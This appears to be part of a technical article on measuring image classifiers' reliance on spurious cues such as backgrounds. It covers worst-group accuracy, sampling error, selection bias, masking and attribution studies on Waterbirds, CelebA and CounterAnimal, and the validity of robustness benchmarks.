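Zheng and colleagues measure how much a classifier relies on spurious correlations by subtracting its worst-group accuracy (WGA) from its average accuracy. As the table shows, this difference depends on how the groups are weighted in the average. Using it this way also assumes that every low group accuracy is a sign of reliance on the cue.

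### Class bias or reliance on a cue

Consider an invented model that recognizes 70% of waterbirds and 99% of landbirds, whatever the background. It is simply too ready to answer "landbird". Its scores on the Waterbirds test images would look much like CLIP's, except for the two gaps:

| Score | CLIP | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| Average, test shares | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Average minus WGA | 21.2 | 22.6 |
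| Split gap | 10.7 | 0 |
| Alignment gap | 13.4 | 0 |

WGA cannot distinguish the two models, and the average minus the WGA makes the invented model look slightly more dependent on the background, even though the background has no effect on it. The invented model has a *class bias*, a tendency to favour one answer over the other. CLIP has a class bias and also depends on the background. Averaged over the two backgrounds, it recognized 79.2% of waterbirds and 94.8% of landbirds, a difference of 15.6 points, in addition to its alignment gap of 13.4 points.

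A very low WGA can be just as ambiguous. When Zheng and colleagues used BLIP, an image-text model, for zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, its WGA was 1.17%. A model that used only the background would have a WGA of 0%, but so would a model that called every picture a landbird, so the WGA alone does not show which of them BLIP resembled. The alignment gap would distinguish the two, because it would be 100 points for the first and zero for the second.

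Class bias is easy to change, and changing it also changes WGA. Suppose CLIP answers "waterbird" when its total evidence for that class passes a threshold, and that this total is normally distributed with the same spread in every group. Lowering the threshold would then raise accuracy on waterbirds and reduce it on landbirds. At the threshold that maximizes WGA, accuracy would be about 82% for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. WGA would be 12 points higher than before, but the alignment gap would still be about 14 points, because moving the threshold doesn't change how much the background affects the total.

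In zero-shot classification, the wording of the class descriptions can have a similar effect. Ranasinghe and colleagues matched each region of the picture with lists of bird species and with the word "background", then classified the bird from the regions that did not match "background". The usual method compares the whole picture with one sentence per class. They report that their results varied substantially with the choice of words. Another CLIP model, which they trained themselves on far fewer images, had its lowest accuracy, 38.8%, on landbirds on water rather than on waterbirds on land. Its alignment gap was 32.5 points.

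In one experiment, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the two training classes by removing images at random from the larger one, which requires no labels for the cue. This improved the WGA on CelebA. By the dataset's counts, it should also have made gender useful as a cue on its own, which it was not before. In the balanced set, answering "blond" for every woman and "dark" for every man would be right for 71% of the images, compared with 50% for a constant answer. The improvement is therefore more likely to come from more frequent "blond" answers than from less reliance on gender.

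On Waterbirds, the same procedure lowered the WGA. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to the landbirds on water, a small group within the larger class. Cutting the number of landbirds to match the waterbirds would leave about 56 of that group's 184 training images. A change in WGA after balancing can come from class bias or from fewer examples of a rare group, so an evaluator needs all four group accuracies to see which ones changed.

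### Sampling error

Another set of 642 waterbirds would have given CLIP a slightly different score. If a model's true accuracy on a kind of image is $p$, the score on $n$ randomly chosen images varies around $p$ with a standard deviation known as the *standard error*:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The evaluator uses the measured accuracy in place of $p$. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. For CLIP on waterbirds on land, the standard error is √(0.701 × 0.299 / 642), or 1.8 points, so the WGA is 70.1%, give or take about 3.5 points.

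For a difference between two groups of different images, the squared standard errors add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{+}^{2} + \mathrm{SE}_{-}^{2}}$$

CLIP's drop is 18.2 ± 4.3 points for waterbirds and 8.6 ± 1.3 points for landbirds. The alignment gap is 13.4 ± 2.3 points, where the standard error is half the square root of the sum of all four squared standard errors. Chance in the choice of photographs is very unlikely to have produced a gap this large. More than nine tenths of the variance comes from the waterbirds, so adding photographs of waterbirds would improve the precision more than adding photographs of landbirds.

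Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. Ranasinghe and colleagues also tested CLIPpy, a version of CLIP they had modified to better track where things are in a picture. Its accuracy was 76.9% for waterbirds on water and 74.9% for waterbirds on land, a drop of 2.0 points with a margin of about 4.7. The true drop could be zero or more than twice the measured one. This uncertainty does not change their main comparison, because the drop for their own CLIP was 32.1 points.

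The margin for CelebA's 180 blond men is about ±7 points when accuracy is near 50%. Sagawa and colleagues published standard errors with the results of their wider search over settings:

| Training method | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% (1.9) | 47.8% (3.7) |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% (1.3) | 83.3% (2.8) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (1.1) | 88.9% (2.3) |

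The formula reproduces all six standard errors if the worst groups contain 642 waterbirds and 180 blond men. The lower two methods both use group labels and clearly beat ordinary training. On CelebA they differ by 5.6 points, or 10 of the 180 men. This difference is much less certain, because its margin of error is about 7 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

The two methods labelled the same photographs, however, so their scores are not independent, and the same is true of one model's scores on matched images. Let $b$ be the share of the $n$ pairs of answers where only the first answer is right and $c$ the share where only the second is right. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, with a standard error of

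$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the same 642 waterbirds had appeared on both backgrounds, and CLIP had classified 20.2% of them correctly only on water and 2.0% correctly only on land. The drop would again be 18.2 points, but its margin of error would be 3.4 points instead of 4.3. To use this formula, an evaluator needs the model's answer for each image, but most papers publish only totals.

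When a model makes no mistakes in a small group, the ordinary formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero. If a model is right on all of 20 photographs, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. None of these formulas accounts for wrong labels. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain some, but they use the uncorrected version because other researchers do. Adding photographs with the same rate of wrong labels would narrow the margins of error without making the score more accurate.

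### Variation between training runs

Training a network involves random choices, usually including the order in which it receives the images, so two runs with the same settings can produce networks that score differently on the same test images. LaBonte and colleagues trained each network three times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, and reported the standard deviation of the results. Sagawa and colleagues reported standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from testing one network on a limited number of images. Both kinds of figure appear after a "±" or in brackets, so a reader has to check which kind a paper reports.

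A claim about a training method has to allow for both. If $R$ runs have an average accuracy of $p$ and a standard deviation of $s$, an approximate standard error for the method is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{method}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because some of the variation between runs also appears in the second term. Suppose three runs average 41.1% on CelebA's 180 images of blond men, with an invented standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The combined standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 3.7 for a single network tested on those images. More runs would barely reduce it, since every run uses the same 180 images. Reporting only the variation between runs would give a standard error of 1.2 points, about a third of the correct figure.

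Three runs are also too few to measure the variation between runs well. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation can plausibly be anything from half the measured value to six times as large. Error bars from three runs may therefore be too short by chance.

The length of training can matter more than the random seed. LaBonte and colleagues also balanced the classes by drawing from the smaller class more often, without removing any images. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. They believe the network overfitted to the small group of blond men, whose photographs it saw repeatedly. In their experiments, stopping at a well-chosen point seemed to prevent most of the drop. Someone who repeated the training with ten seeds but always stopped at the same late point would get consistent results and miss the effect of training length.

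### The lowest of several noisy scores

Even if every group accuracy is right on average, the WGA is too low on average. The minimum tends to pick out whichever group had the worst luck. If $k$ groups have the same true accuracy $p$ and the same number of images $n$, the expected WGA is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WGA}] \approx p - m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $m_k$ is how far the lowest of $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve falls below the mean on average. It is 0.56 for two groups, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight.

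If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups of 180 images, the standard error for each group is 3.0 points, and the expected worst-group accuracy (WGA) is about 77%. The average accuracy doesn't have this downward bias, so the gap between the average and the WGA would be about 3 points even though the model treats every group alike. With eight groups of the same size, the gap would be more than 4 points.

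The effect is negligible for OpenAI's CLIP, because its second-lowest group is 18 points above the lowest and chance is very unlikely to reverse their order. CLIPpy's two waterbird groups are only 2 points apart, so either could be the worse one. If their true accuracies are equal, the lower score understates the WGA by about one point. The effect therefore lowers the measured WGA more for methods that even out the groups than for ordinary training, and a comparison by WGA slightly understates the advantage of those methods.

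An evaluator can avoid the bias by using some of the test images to identify the worst group and the rest to measure its accuracy. Measuring on fewer images widens the margin of error, which is a problem when there are only 180. Evaluators often do better to name a group in advance, such as blond men, and report its accuracy whether or not it turns out to be the lowest.

### The best and worst of several backgrounds

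Selecting splits by a model's own scores creates a larger bias, because chance then acts on both ends of the gap. CounterAnimal's makers chose the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy for each animal. Suppose an animal has photographs on five backgrounds, 130 on each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 130), or 4.0 points. The highest of five draws from a standard bell curve lies 1.16 above the mean on average, and the lowest lies 1.16 below it. The expected gap between the best and worst background is

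$$2 \times 1.16 \times 4.0 \approx 9 \text{ points}$$

although the background has no effect at all. A rule that keeps an animal only if its gap exceeds five points would do little to help, since about nine in ten such animals would pass.

Subtracting 9 points from every gap found this way would be wrong, because the selection bias is largest when the true differences between backgrounds are smallest. If one background is much easier than the others, it will score highest in almost any sample, and selection will add little to the gap.

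Measuring the gap on a fresh sample of photographs removes the bias. Chance differences in the first set do not carry over, so the expected gap in the example falls to zero, while a real difference between the backgrounds would remain. Dividing the existing photographs in half also works, but gives larger standard errors.

Testing a second model on the same photographs removes only part of the bias. If one background happened to have several blurry photographs, those are probably hard for the second model too. Suppose the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers on individual photographs is 0.5, and the second model is also 70% accurate on every background. Its expected gap would be half of the first model's, or between 4 and 5 points. A gap that persists across many models can therefore still be partly due to the selection if every model was tested on the photographs used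 to make that selection.

### Choosing a model by worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually train a network with many different settings and keep the best. For each dataset and type of network, Mitchell and colleagues tested all 110 combinations of 11 values for the balance between two training goals, 5 learning rates and 2 strengths of a penalty on large weights. They kept the combination with the highest WGA on the validation partition.

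If Sagawa and colleagues had chosen settings on the test images, the winning score would have been partly luck. Suppose all 110 settings have a true accuracy of 85% on CelebA's 180 blond men and their errors are independent. The best score would then be almost 7 points too high on average. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still grow with the number of settings tried, and a method with more settings to adjust would look better for that reason alone. To limit this advantage in their own search, Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO's extra setting with only one penalty strength per dataset. Choosing on validation images and scoring the winner once on separate test images removes the inflation.

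Computing WGA on the validation images requires group labels. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. In the CelebA experiments with a strong penalty, ordinary training had an average accuracy 2.3 points higher than group DRO's, but a far lower WGA. A method that trains without group labels may therefore still depend on them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, which uses the labels only to choose its settings.

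The labelled validation groups also need to be large enough. Waterbirds has 133 validation images of waterbirds on land, and at 85% accuracy the standard error for that group is 3.1 points. If the validation set had been split at random from the training data, the group would have had about 13 images and a standard error of about 10 points. The test score of the chosen network would still be an unbiased measure of its accuracy on the group, but the choice among settings would be close to random.

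Zheng and colleagues choose a network without any group labels made by people. They caption the images with a model such as BLIP, take the nouns and adjectives as attributes, and form a group from each combination of class and attribute. They then select the network with the highest equal-weight average over these groups on the validation partition:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pseudo}} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|Y|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{y \in Y}\mathrm{Acc}_{y,a}$$

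The average score over many small groups is more stable than the lowest score. One captioning model produced 144 attributes for Waterbirds, which makes 288 groups with roughly 18 validation images each on average. The lowest of 288 scores would mostly reflect chance. But the average gives every attribute the same weight, so a failure on the few groups defined by the background can have little effect on it when most attributes are unrelated to the background.

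## Finding out whether the cue causes the gap

A gap too large to be due to chance shows that one set of images is harder for the model than the other. The background may cause the gap, but so may any other difference between the sets, such as the size of the animals. To attribute the gap to the cue, an evaluator has to estimate how much of the gap would remain if both sets had the same cue.

A cue can produce an accuracy gap in two ways. It can help the model when it agrees with the label, as when a pond lets a model recognize a blurry duck, or mislead the model when it disagrees, as when a lawn makes a model call a duck a hen. Both count as reliance on the cue, but they lead to different errors. A misleading cue shifts the model's answers towards one particular wrong class. When a helpful cue is missing, the model has less information, and its errors look like those on any difficult picture.

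### Rival causes and their checks

Five other causes can lower accuracy on the harder split, and each has its own check:

| Rival cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Smaller or partly hidden objects | Compare the splits among objects of similar size and visibility |
| Unusual poses | Compare the splits within each pose, or show the same object with both cues |
| Look-alike classes | Merge classes that people confuse and score the answers again |
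| Wrong labels | Ask people to relabel a sample from both splits |
| Few training examples | Test a cue that is equally rare in every class |

Size alone can create a large gap. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of large animals and 60% of small ones on any background. If 80% of the animals in the easier split are large, but only 40% of those in the harder split, the model scores 84% and 72%. To remove this effect, an evaluator can divide the photographs into size bands $s$, calculate the gap within each band, and average the results with weights $w_s$ that add up to 1:

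$$\text{adjusted gap} = \sum_s w_s\left(\mathrm{Acc}_s^{+} - \mathrm{Acc}_s^{-}\right)$$

In this example the raw gap is 12 points and the adjusted gap is zero.

The same formula works for pose, as long as both splits contain each pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) suggests that the flamingos in CounterAnimal may be hard because of their pose. The easy background for flamingos is water and the hard one is sky. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, with its neck and legs stretched out, so that split may contain no standing flamingos to compare with those in the water. If so, no adjustment can separate pose from background, and the evaluator would have to edit the pictures to put the flying birds in front of water.

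When a label is wrong, a model's correct answer is counted as an error. If a model is 90% accurate on correctly labelled photographs, and 2% of the labels are wrong in one split and 10% in the other, it will score about 88% and 81%. The people who relabel the sample should not know which split a photograph comes from, and ideally they should not see the background either, because it may influence them too.

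The effect of having few training examples is harder to separate from the effect of the cue, because the spurious correlation itself makes some combinations rare. The Waterbirds training set contains only 56 waterbirds on land. A network trained on it may do badly on new images of waterbirds on land because it associates land with landbirds, or because it had too few examples of that combination. An evaluator could add a third background, such as snow, behind 5% of the birds in each class. Snow would be rare but wouldn't predict either class, so a drop in accuracy on those images would show how much rarity alone can reduce accuracy.

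The direction of the errors provides a check against several of these causes at once. Let $y$ be the true class and $s$ the class that the cue suggests. The evaluator compares how often the model answers $s$ when the cue points to $s$ and when it points to $y$:

$$\text{pull} = P(\hat{y} = s \mid y, \text{cue for } s) - P(\hat{y} = s \mid y, \text{cue for } y)$$

Suppose a network trained on Spawrious, the dog dataset, misclassifies 25% of dachshunds in snow as labradors, but only 5% of dachshunds on mountains. The effect of the snow background on this error is then 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 5% accounts for any general resemblance between the two breeds.

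A pull of zero does not rule out the cue as the cause of the gap, because a model may spread its errors over many classes when the images merely lack a helpful background.

### Removing the backgrounds from CounterAnimal

A more direct test is to remove the cue from both splits. If the background causes the whole gap, removing it should close the gap. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tried this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) on CounterAnimal, whose two splits contain different photographs of each animal.

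They used HQES, a segmentation model that divides a photograph into regions and returns a mask, or outline, for each. They discarded masks that were tiny, consisted of more than 30 separate pieces, or covered most of the picture's corners and edge midpoints and were therefore probably background. For each remaining mask, they painted everything outside it grey, cropped the picture to the region inside, and enlarged the crop to the usual input size. CLIP then classified the result.

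Each photograph usually has several masks, so Rubinstein and colleagues also had to choose the one that contains the animal. They did this in two ways. The first was to take the mask on which CLIP gave the highest probability to the true label. The second did not use the label and took the mask on which five CLIP models had the highest average confidence in their predictions.

They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the mask as an extra layer of the image. The mask tells AlphaCLIP where to focus, but the background stays in the picture. For comparison with HQES, they obtained masks from FT-Dinosaur, a network that learned to separate objects without labelled outlines. The gaps between the easy and hard photographs, in percentage points, were:

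| Masks from | Mask chosen by | CLIP, grey background and crop | AlphaCLIP, background kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | Not applicable | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| HQES | True label | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| HQES | Certainty of five models | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| FT-Dinosaur | True label | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| FT-Dinosaur | Certainty of five models | 13.1 | 17.2 |

With the best masks, the CLIP gap shrank by 6.5 points, but more than half remained. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that the hard photographs might be harder by about 8 to 10 points for reasons other than the background. They repeated the test on the other CLIP models evaluated in the CounterAnimal paper, and every model still had a gap of more than five points. For two of them, the gap barely changed without the background.

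To see what the remainder measures, write $\mathrm{Acc}(a,b)$ for the accuracy on animals from split $a$ with backgrounds from split $b$, where $e$ stands for easy and $h$ for hard. The gap is the sum of two differences:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(e,e) - \mathrm{Acc}(h,h) = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(e,e) - \mathrm{Acc}(e,h)\right] + \left[\mathrm{Acc}(e,h) - \mathrm{Acc}(h,h)\right]$$

The first bracket compares the same animals on different backgrounds, so it measures the effect of the background. The second compares different animals on the same kind of background. The 8.5 points correspond to the second bracket, with plain grey in place of the hard backgrounds. They include the effects of differences in pose, lighting, sharpness, colouring and how much of the animal is hidden, as well as any luck in the original selection of the splits.

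Using the true label to choose the mask is an obvious weakness, because it gives the model several attempts at each photograph and keeps the best one. This could shrink the gap artificially, since the hard split has more errors to correct. It could also select a patch of snow instead of the polar bear, if the snow makes the model more likely to predict "ice bear". Choosing the mask without the label largely answers this objection, since it left a gap of 8.8 points, and the difference from 8.5 is well within sampling error.

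Rubinstein and colleagues also checked the label-based choice on Waterbirds, where accurate outlines of the birds exist. In a random sample of 100 images, it chose something other than the bird only five times. Worst-group accuracy was 83.6% on the unedited pictures, 96.0% with these masks and 96.7% with the accurate outlines. This is a useful control for the CounterAnimal result, because random assignment makes the two sets of birds in Waterbirds comparable, and removing the background eliminated most of the errors in the worst group. Most of the gap on CounterAnimal remained after the same treatment.

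The estimate that the background accounts for 6.5 points is less certain than the finding that a gap remains. Cropping removes the animal's surroundings but also enlarges the animal. If the animals in the hard split tend to be smaller, enlargement alone would close some of the gap, and the estimate would wrongly attribute that part to the background. Cropping the photographs without painting anything grey would show how much of the gap enlargement closes.

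Errors in the masks have the opposite effect. FT-Dinosaur's masks, which fit objects less closely than HQES's in a separate test, gave a gap four points larger. Better masks than HQES's might reduce the gap further. Even a perfect mask leaves the outline of whatever stood in front of the animal, such as blades of grass across its legs.

AlphaCLIP's results are weaker evidence about the background's effect, because the model can still see the background. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy with the label-chosen HQES masks was 89.1%, about seven points below that of CLIP with grey backgrounds. On CounterAnimal, those masks raised AlphaCLIP's accuracy from 79.0% to 84.4% on easy photographs and from 62.0% to 69.2% on hard ones. The gap shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but even this small improvement is doubtful, because it came partly from both scores moving closer to 100%. The hard split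 had 1.8 times the easy split's error rate before the change and twice that rate afterwards.

### Sorting errors by the region behind them

Agarwal and colleagues identified the part of each CounterAnimal picture that led CLIP to its answer. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), uses the small square patches that a vision transformer cuts an image into. The transformer computes a list of numbers for each patch, and CCI groups patches with similar lists, so one group might cover a bird's body and another the water around it.

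The method then hides one group at a time. The network uses a mechanism called attention to collect information from the patches, and CCI blocks that flow for the hidden group in every layer. If $s$ is the similarity between the image and the text for a class, and $s_k$ is the similarity with group $k$ hidden, the group's importance is its share of the total drop:

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

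For each misclassified photograph, Agarwal and colleagues mapped the image regions that supported the class CLIP had wrongly chosen. They used a segmentation model to outline the foreground, then compared the map's overlap with the foreground and with the background to decide which had driven the error. For errors they attributed to the foreground, they also asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes looked alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

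They applied this to a CLIP ViT-B/16 model, which misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven shares were 6.23% and 7.26%. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because the shares for the whole dataset, 6.7% for background-driven errors and 60.4% for confusions between look-alikes, add up to more than the error rate. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of all photographs in the easy split and 3.4% in the hard split, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap.

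Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background. The low figures are good evidence that the hard backgrounds seldom produce the wrong answer by themselves, but weaker evidence that backgrounds have little to do with the gap, because the method sorts only the errors. In one of the paper's examples, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water. If the same bird stood on dry ground, CLIP might mistake it for a similar bird, and the map would then highlight the bird. The method would count the error as foreground-driven, even though the missing water had caused it.

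This may be why the two studies give such different estimates. Rubinstein and colleagues' test uses grey backgrounds, which remove the benefit of the water in the easy split, so it measures that effect. They estimated the background's share at 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 in the other study. They also used a larger CLIP model and enlarged the animals, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Sorting the correct answers as well as the errors would help settle this. If the background had driven many more correct answers in the easy split than in the hard one, the small number of background-driven errors would be misleading.

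An error can also fall into more than one category. Suppose CLIP calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear. The two species look alike, and grass is also a cue for brown bears. The map may highlight the animal because most of the evidence for "bear" is there, even if the grass changed the prediction from polar bear to brown bear.

The maps can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested them by gradually replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Accuracy averaged 0.18 over this process with CCI's ranking and 0.25 with the best earlier method's, so CCI was better at finding pixels that matter. The test does not show that CCI correctly measures how much a prediction depends on an animal and how much on its surroundings. Hiding one group at a time can also miss evidence that appears in two groups, because the network can still use the other one.

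The outlines are probably a smaller source of error. On 12,419 ImageNet pictures, the automatic outlines and those supplied with the dataset had a mean intersection over union of 93%. But the segmentation model was instructed to include all foreground objects, so an error caused by an accompanying object counts as foreground-driven. In CounterAnimal, for example, the hard background for dung beetles is a human hand, which the outline may well have included.

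### COVAR and controlled changes to one picture

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset called COVAR to vary the possible causes separately. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. They then made 11 more versions of each of these 33,000 pictures by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, bringing the total to 396,000.

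CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on the 33,000 pictures with new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

This seems to contradict the paper's criticism of CounterAnimal, since backgrounds appear to matter a great deal. But the comparison is between untouched photographs and the output of an editing model, which may have altered the object despite the instruction to leave it intact, and is more likely to spoil a slug than a warplane. Xiao and colleagues avoided this weakness in ImageNet-9 by using Mixed-Same as the baseline. COVAR allows a fairer test because some of its 20 settings suit some of the classes. For example, an evaluator could compare edited images of camels in the desert with edited images of camels in the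 living room.

Damage to the object cannot easily explain the pattern of wrong answers. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over all the pictures with a railway track, the leading classes were locomotive, bullet train and freight car, although the same objects appear in every setting and only one of the 33 classes is a kind of train. On the rocky shore, the leading classes were water ouzel and hermit crab. Both are among the 33 classes, so some of those answers were correct, and a proper measure of the setting's effect on predictions would exclude pictures of those two animals.

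The modified versions show how the rival causes interact with the background. The table below gives the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on four of the subsets. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
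| New background, upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| New background, different viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 12.4% |
| New background, smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object reduce accuracy by about the same amount, but shrinking the object produces twice as many background-driven errors. In one example, CLIP recognized an African elephant on a railway track but labeled the picture a freight car when the elephant was made smaller. Shrinking the object removes detail and adds scenery, because an image generator fills the space around it.

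Small object size is therefore a rival explanation for the gap, but models also depend more on the cue when objects are small. Adjusting the gap for size is still correct when the question is whether the two splits differ only in their backgrounds. But an evaluator should look at the gap in each size band before averaging, because a model may ignore the background behind large animals and depend heavily on it behind small ones, and the average would hide that difference.

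### The case for CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal was designed with some of these objections in mind. Its photographs were cleaned to remove wrong labels and small or hidden animals, which reduces two of the rival causes, though the splits can still differ in pose or lighting. The easy background was also usually the more common one in web images, which a spurious correlation would require.

Their other argument is that if the hard photographs were simply harder, models trained on ImageNet should lose as much accuracy on them as CLIP does. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that an ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points, while OpenAI's CLIP with the same architecture lost 16.5. But when they used an ImageNet model to choose the splits, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 lost more than CLIP, 18.4 points against 17.1. The choice of splits could therefore explain much of the difference. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14, the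 type of CLIP model that Rubinstein and colleagues tested, lost almost as much on the splits chosen with the ImageNet model (14.1 points) as on the original ones (15.1), so some of its difficulty evidently does not depend on which kind of model was used to select the photographs.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also argue that CLIP's training method should make a model learn such associations. In their mathematical model, every image has one feature that defines the class and one that usually accompanies it. They prove that if the second feature is strong enough and almost always agrees with the class, a simplified CLIP will be wrong on about half or more of the images where the two disagree. They then fine-tuned real CLIP models on pictures in which 80% of each class had that class's own background colour. On test pictures with the colours reassigned, CLIP's training method was no more robust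 than ordinary training. These results make it plausible that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but they don't measure how much of the gap on real animals comes from that reliance.

Some of their additional results bear on look-alike classes. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap was 15.1 points when only the first answer counted. When they counted the right class anywhere in the model's top five guesses, accuracy was 96.1% on easy photographs and 93.2% on hard ones, and the gap fell to 2.9 points. So when CLIP's first answer was wrong, it had usually ranked the right class only slightly lower. As with AlphaCLIP, the gap shrank partly because both scores are close to 100%. The hard split still had 1.8 times the error rate of the easy one, compared with twice for first answers.

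In another test, they let each model choose from only the 20 classes that the selecting model confused most often with the animal, instead of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The same CLIP model's accuracy rose by just one point on easy photographs and two on hard ones, so most of its errors already fell within those 20. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that confusions between similar classes dominate. But a model may also confuse two animals that live in the same surroundings, so the result does not show that the animals' appearance alone is responsible. Testing this would require listing the class that each hard background suggests and measuring how much the background shifts predictions towards that class.

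The evidence supports a background effect on CounterAnimal that is smaller than the raw gap. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the effect estimated from the masks is somewhat less than half the gap, though the exact share is quite uncertain.

### Validity of whole benchmarks

Researchers use these benchmarks to decide which training methods reduce reliance on spurious correlations. If a benchmark's low scores have other causes, they may choose the wrong method. Bell and colleagues began with the published results of *Change is Hard* (2023), which compared 22 training methods on several benchmarks. They checked whether the methods with high worst-group accuracy on one benchmark also scored high on another.

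Methods that did well on one benchmark often did not do well on another. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, which retrains only the last layer, was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on these two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the negative correlation did not result from every method scoring nearly perfectly on one of them.

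Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of this kind. Ordinary training must produce unequal accuracy across the groups (*ERM failure*). Different methods must differ in worst-group accuracy (*discriminative power*). The benchmark should also rank methods much as similar benchmarks do and differently from dissimilar ones (*convergent validity*).

Judging which benchmarks are similar requires a measure of how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. For this they train the same network twice. One version, $M_{ERM}$, has ordinary training. For the other, $M_{RW}$, each training image has a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its group, so the small groups matter as much as the large ones and the spurious attribute no longer pays. The statistic $K$ compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the correct labels $Y$ for the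 test images $X$ of the worst group (WG):

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{RW})}{P(Y_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}} \mid X_{\text{test}}^{\text{WG}}, M_{ERM})}$$

For a single image, a probability of 0.75 from the reweighted model and 0.20 from the ordinary one would give $\log(0.75/0.20) = 1.32$. A value near zero means that reweighting made little difference, and a negative value means that it made things worse. Their results for nine image benchmarks were:

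| Benchmark | $K$ | Standard deviation of accuracy across groups, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 points |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 points |
| CMNIST (coloured digits) | 0.80 | 35.7 points |
| Animals and plants of Asia and Europe | 0.22 | 6.5 points |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 points |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 points |
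| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 points |

Waterbirds and NICO++ have similar variation across groups but very different values of $K$. An evaluator who looked only at the unequal accuracies would treat them as the same problem. Giving more weight to the rare combinations did not help on NICO++, so its accuracy gaps probably have another cause, perhaps classes that are hard in every context. There is no particular reason to expect a method that works well on Waterbirds to work on NICO++.

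Bell and colleagues tested $K$ by altering Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the link between bird and background, and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise or replaced them with grey. It also rose when they added noise to the birds, which makes the network rely more on the background. Such experiments need not change the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, so the changes in $K$ are good evidence that it responds to the cue.

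Comparing $K$ between datasets is harder, because weighting by group size also balances the classes. Only 15% of CelebA's training images show blond people, but they get half of the total weight when the reweighted network is trained. That network should therefore be more likely to predict "blond" for anyone, and its probability of "blond" for blond men would rise even if gender had no effect on its predictions. CelebA's high value may therefore include a good deal of class bias. Replacing the ordinary network in the formula with one trained with equal weights for the classes, but not for the groups within them, would separate class bias from the effect of gender.

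A low $K$ also has more than one explanation. If a group has only a few training images, a large weight may lead the network to memorize them, which need not improve its performance on new images of that group. Reweighting might then have failed to stop the network from depending on the context.

For the third requirement, Bell and colleagues compared each benchmark with the others to see whether agreement on the methods declined as the difference in $K$ grew. The decline was steepest for Waterbirds and Citybirds and nearly absent for ImageNetBG and for the animals and plants. The animals and plants had passed the first two requirements even though they contain no cue a model can use, so those two requirements are not enough.

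Some of the disagreement between benchmarks is also noise. Citybirds and Waterbirds have the same $K$, but a different method came first on each, and those two methods were only 0.3 points apart on Waterbirds. Differences that small can determine which of 22 methods comes first, so the correlation across all the methods is better evidence than how one benchmark's top method ranks on another.

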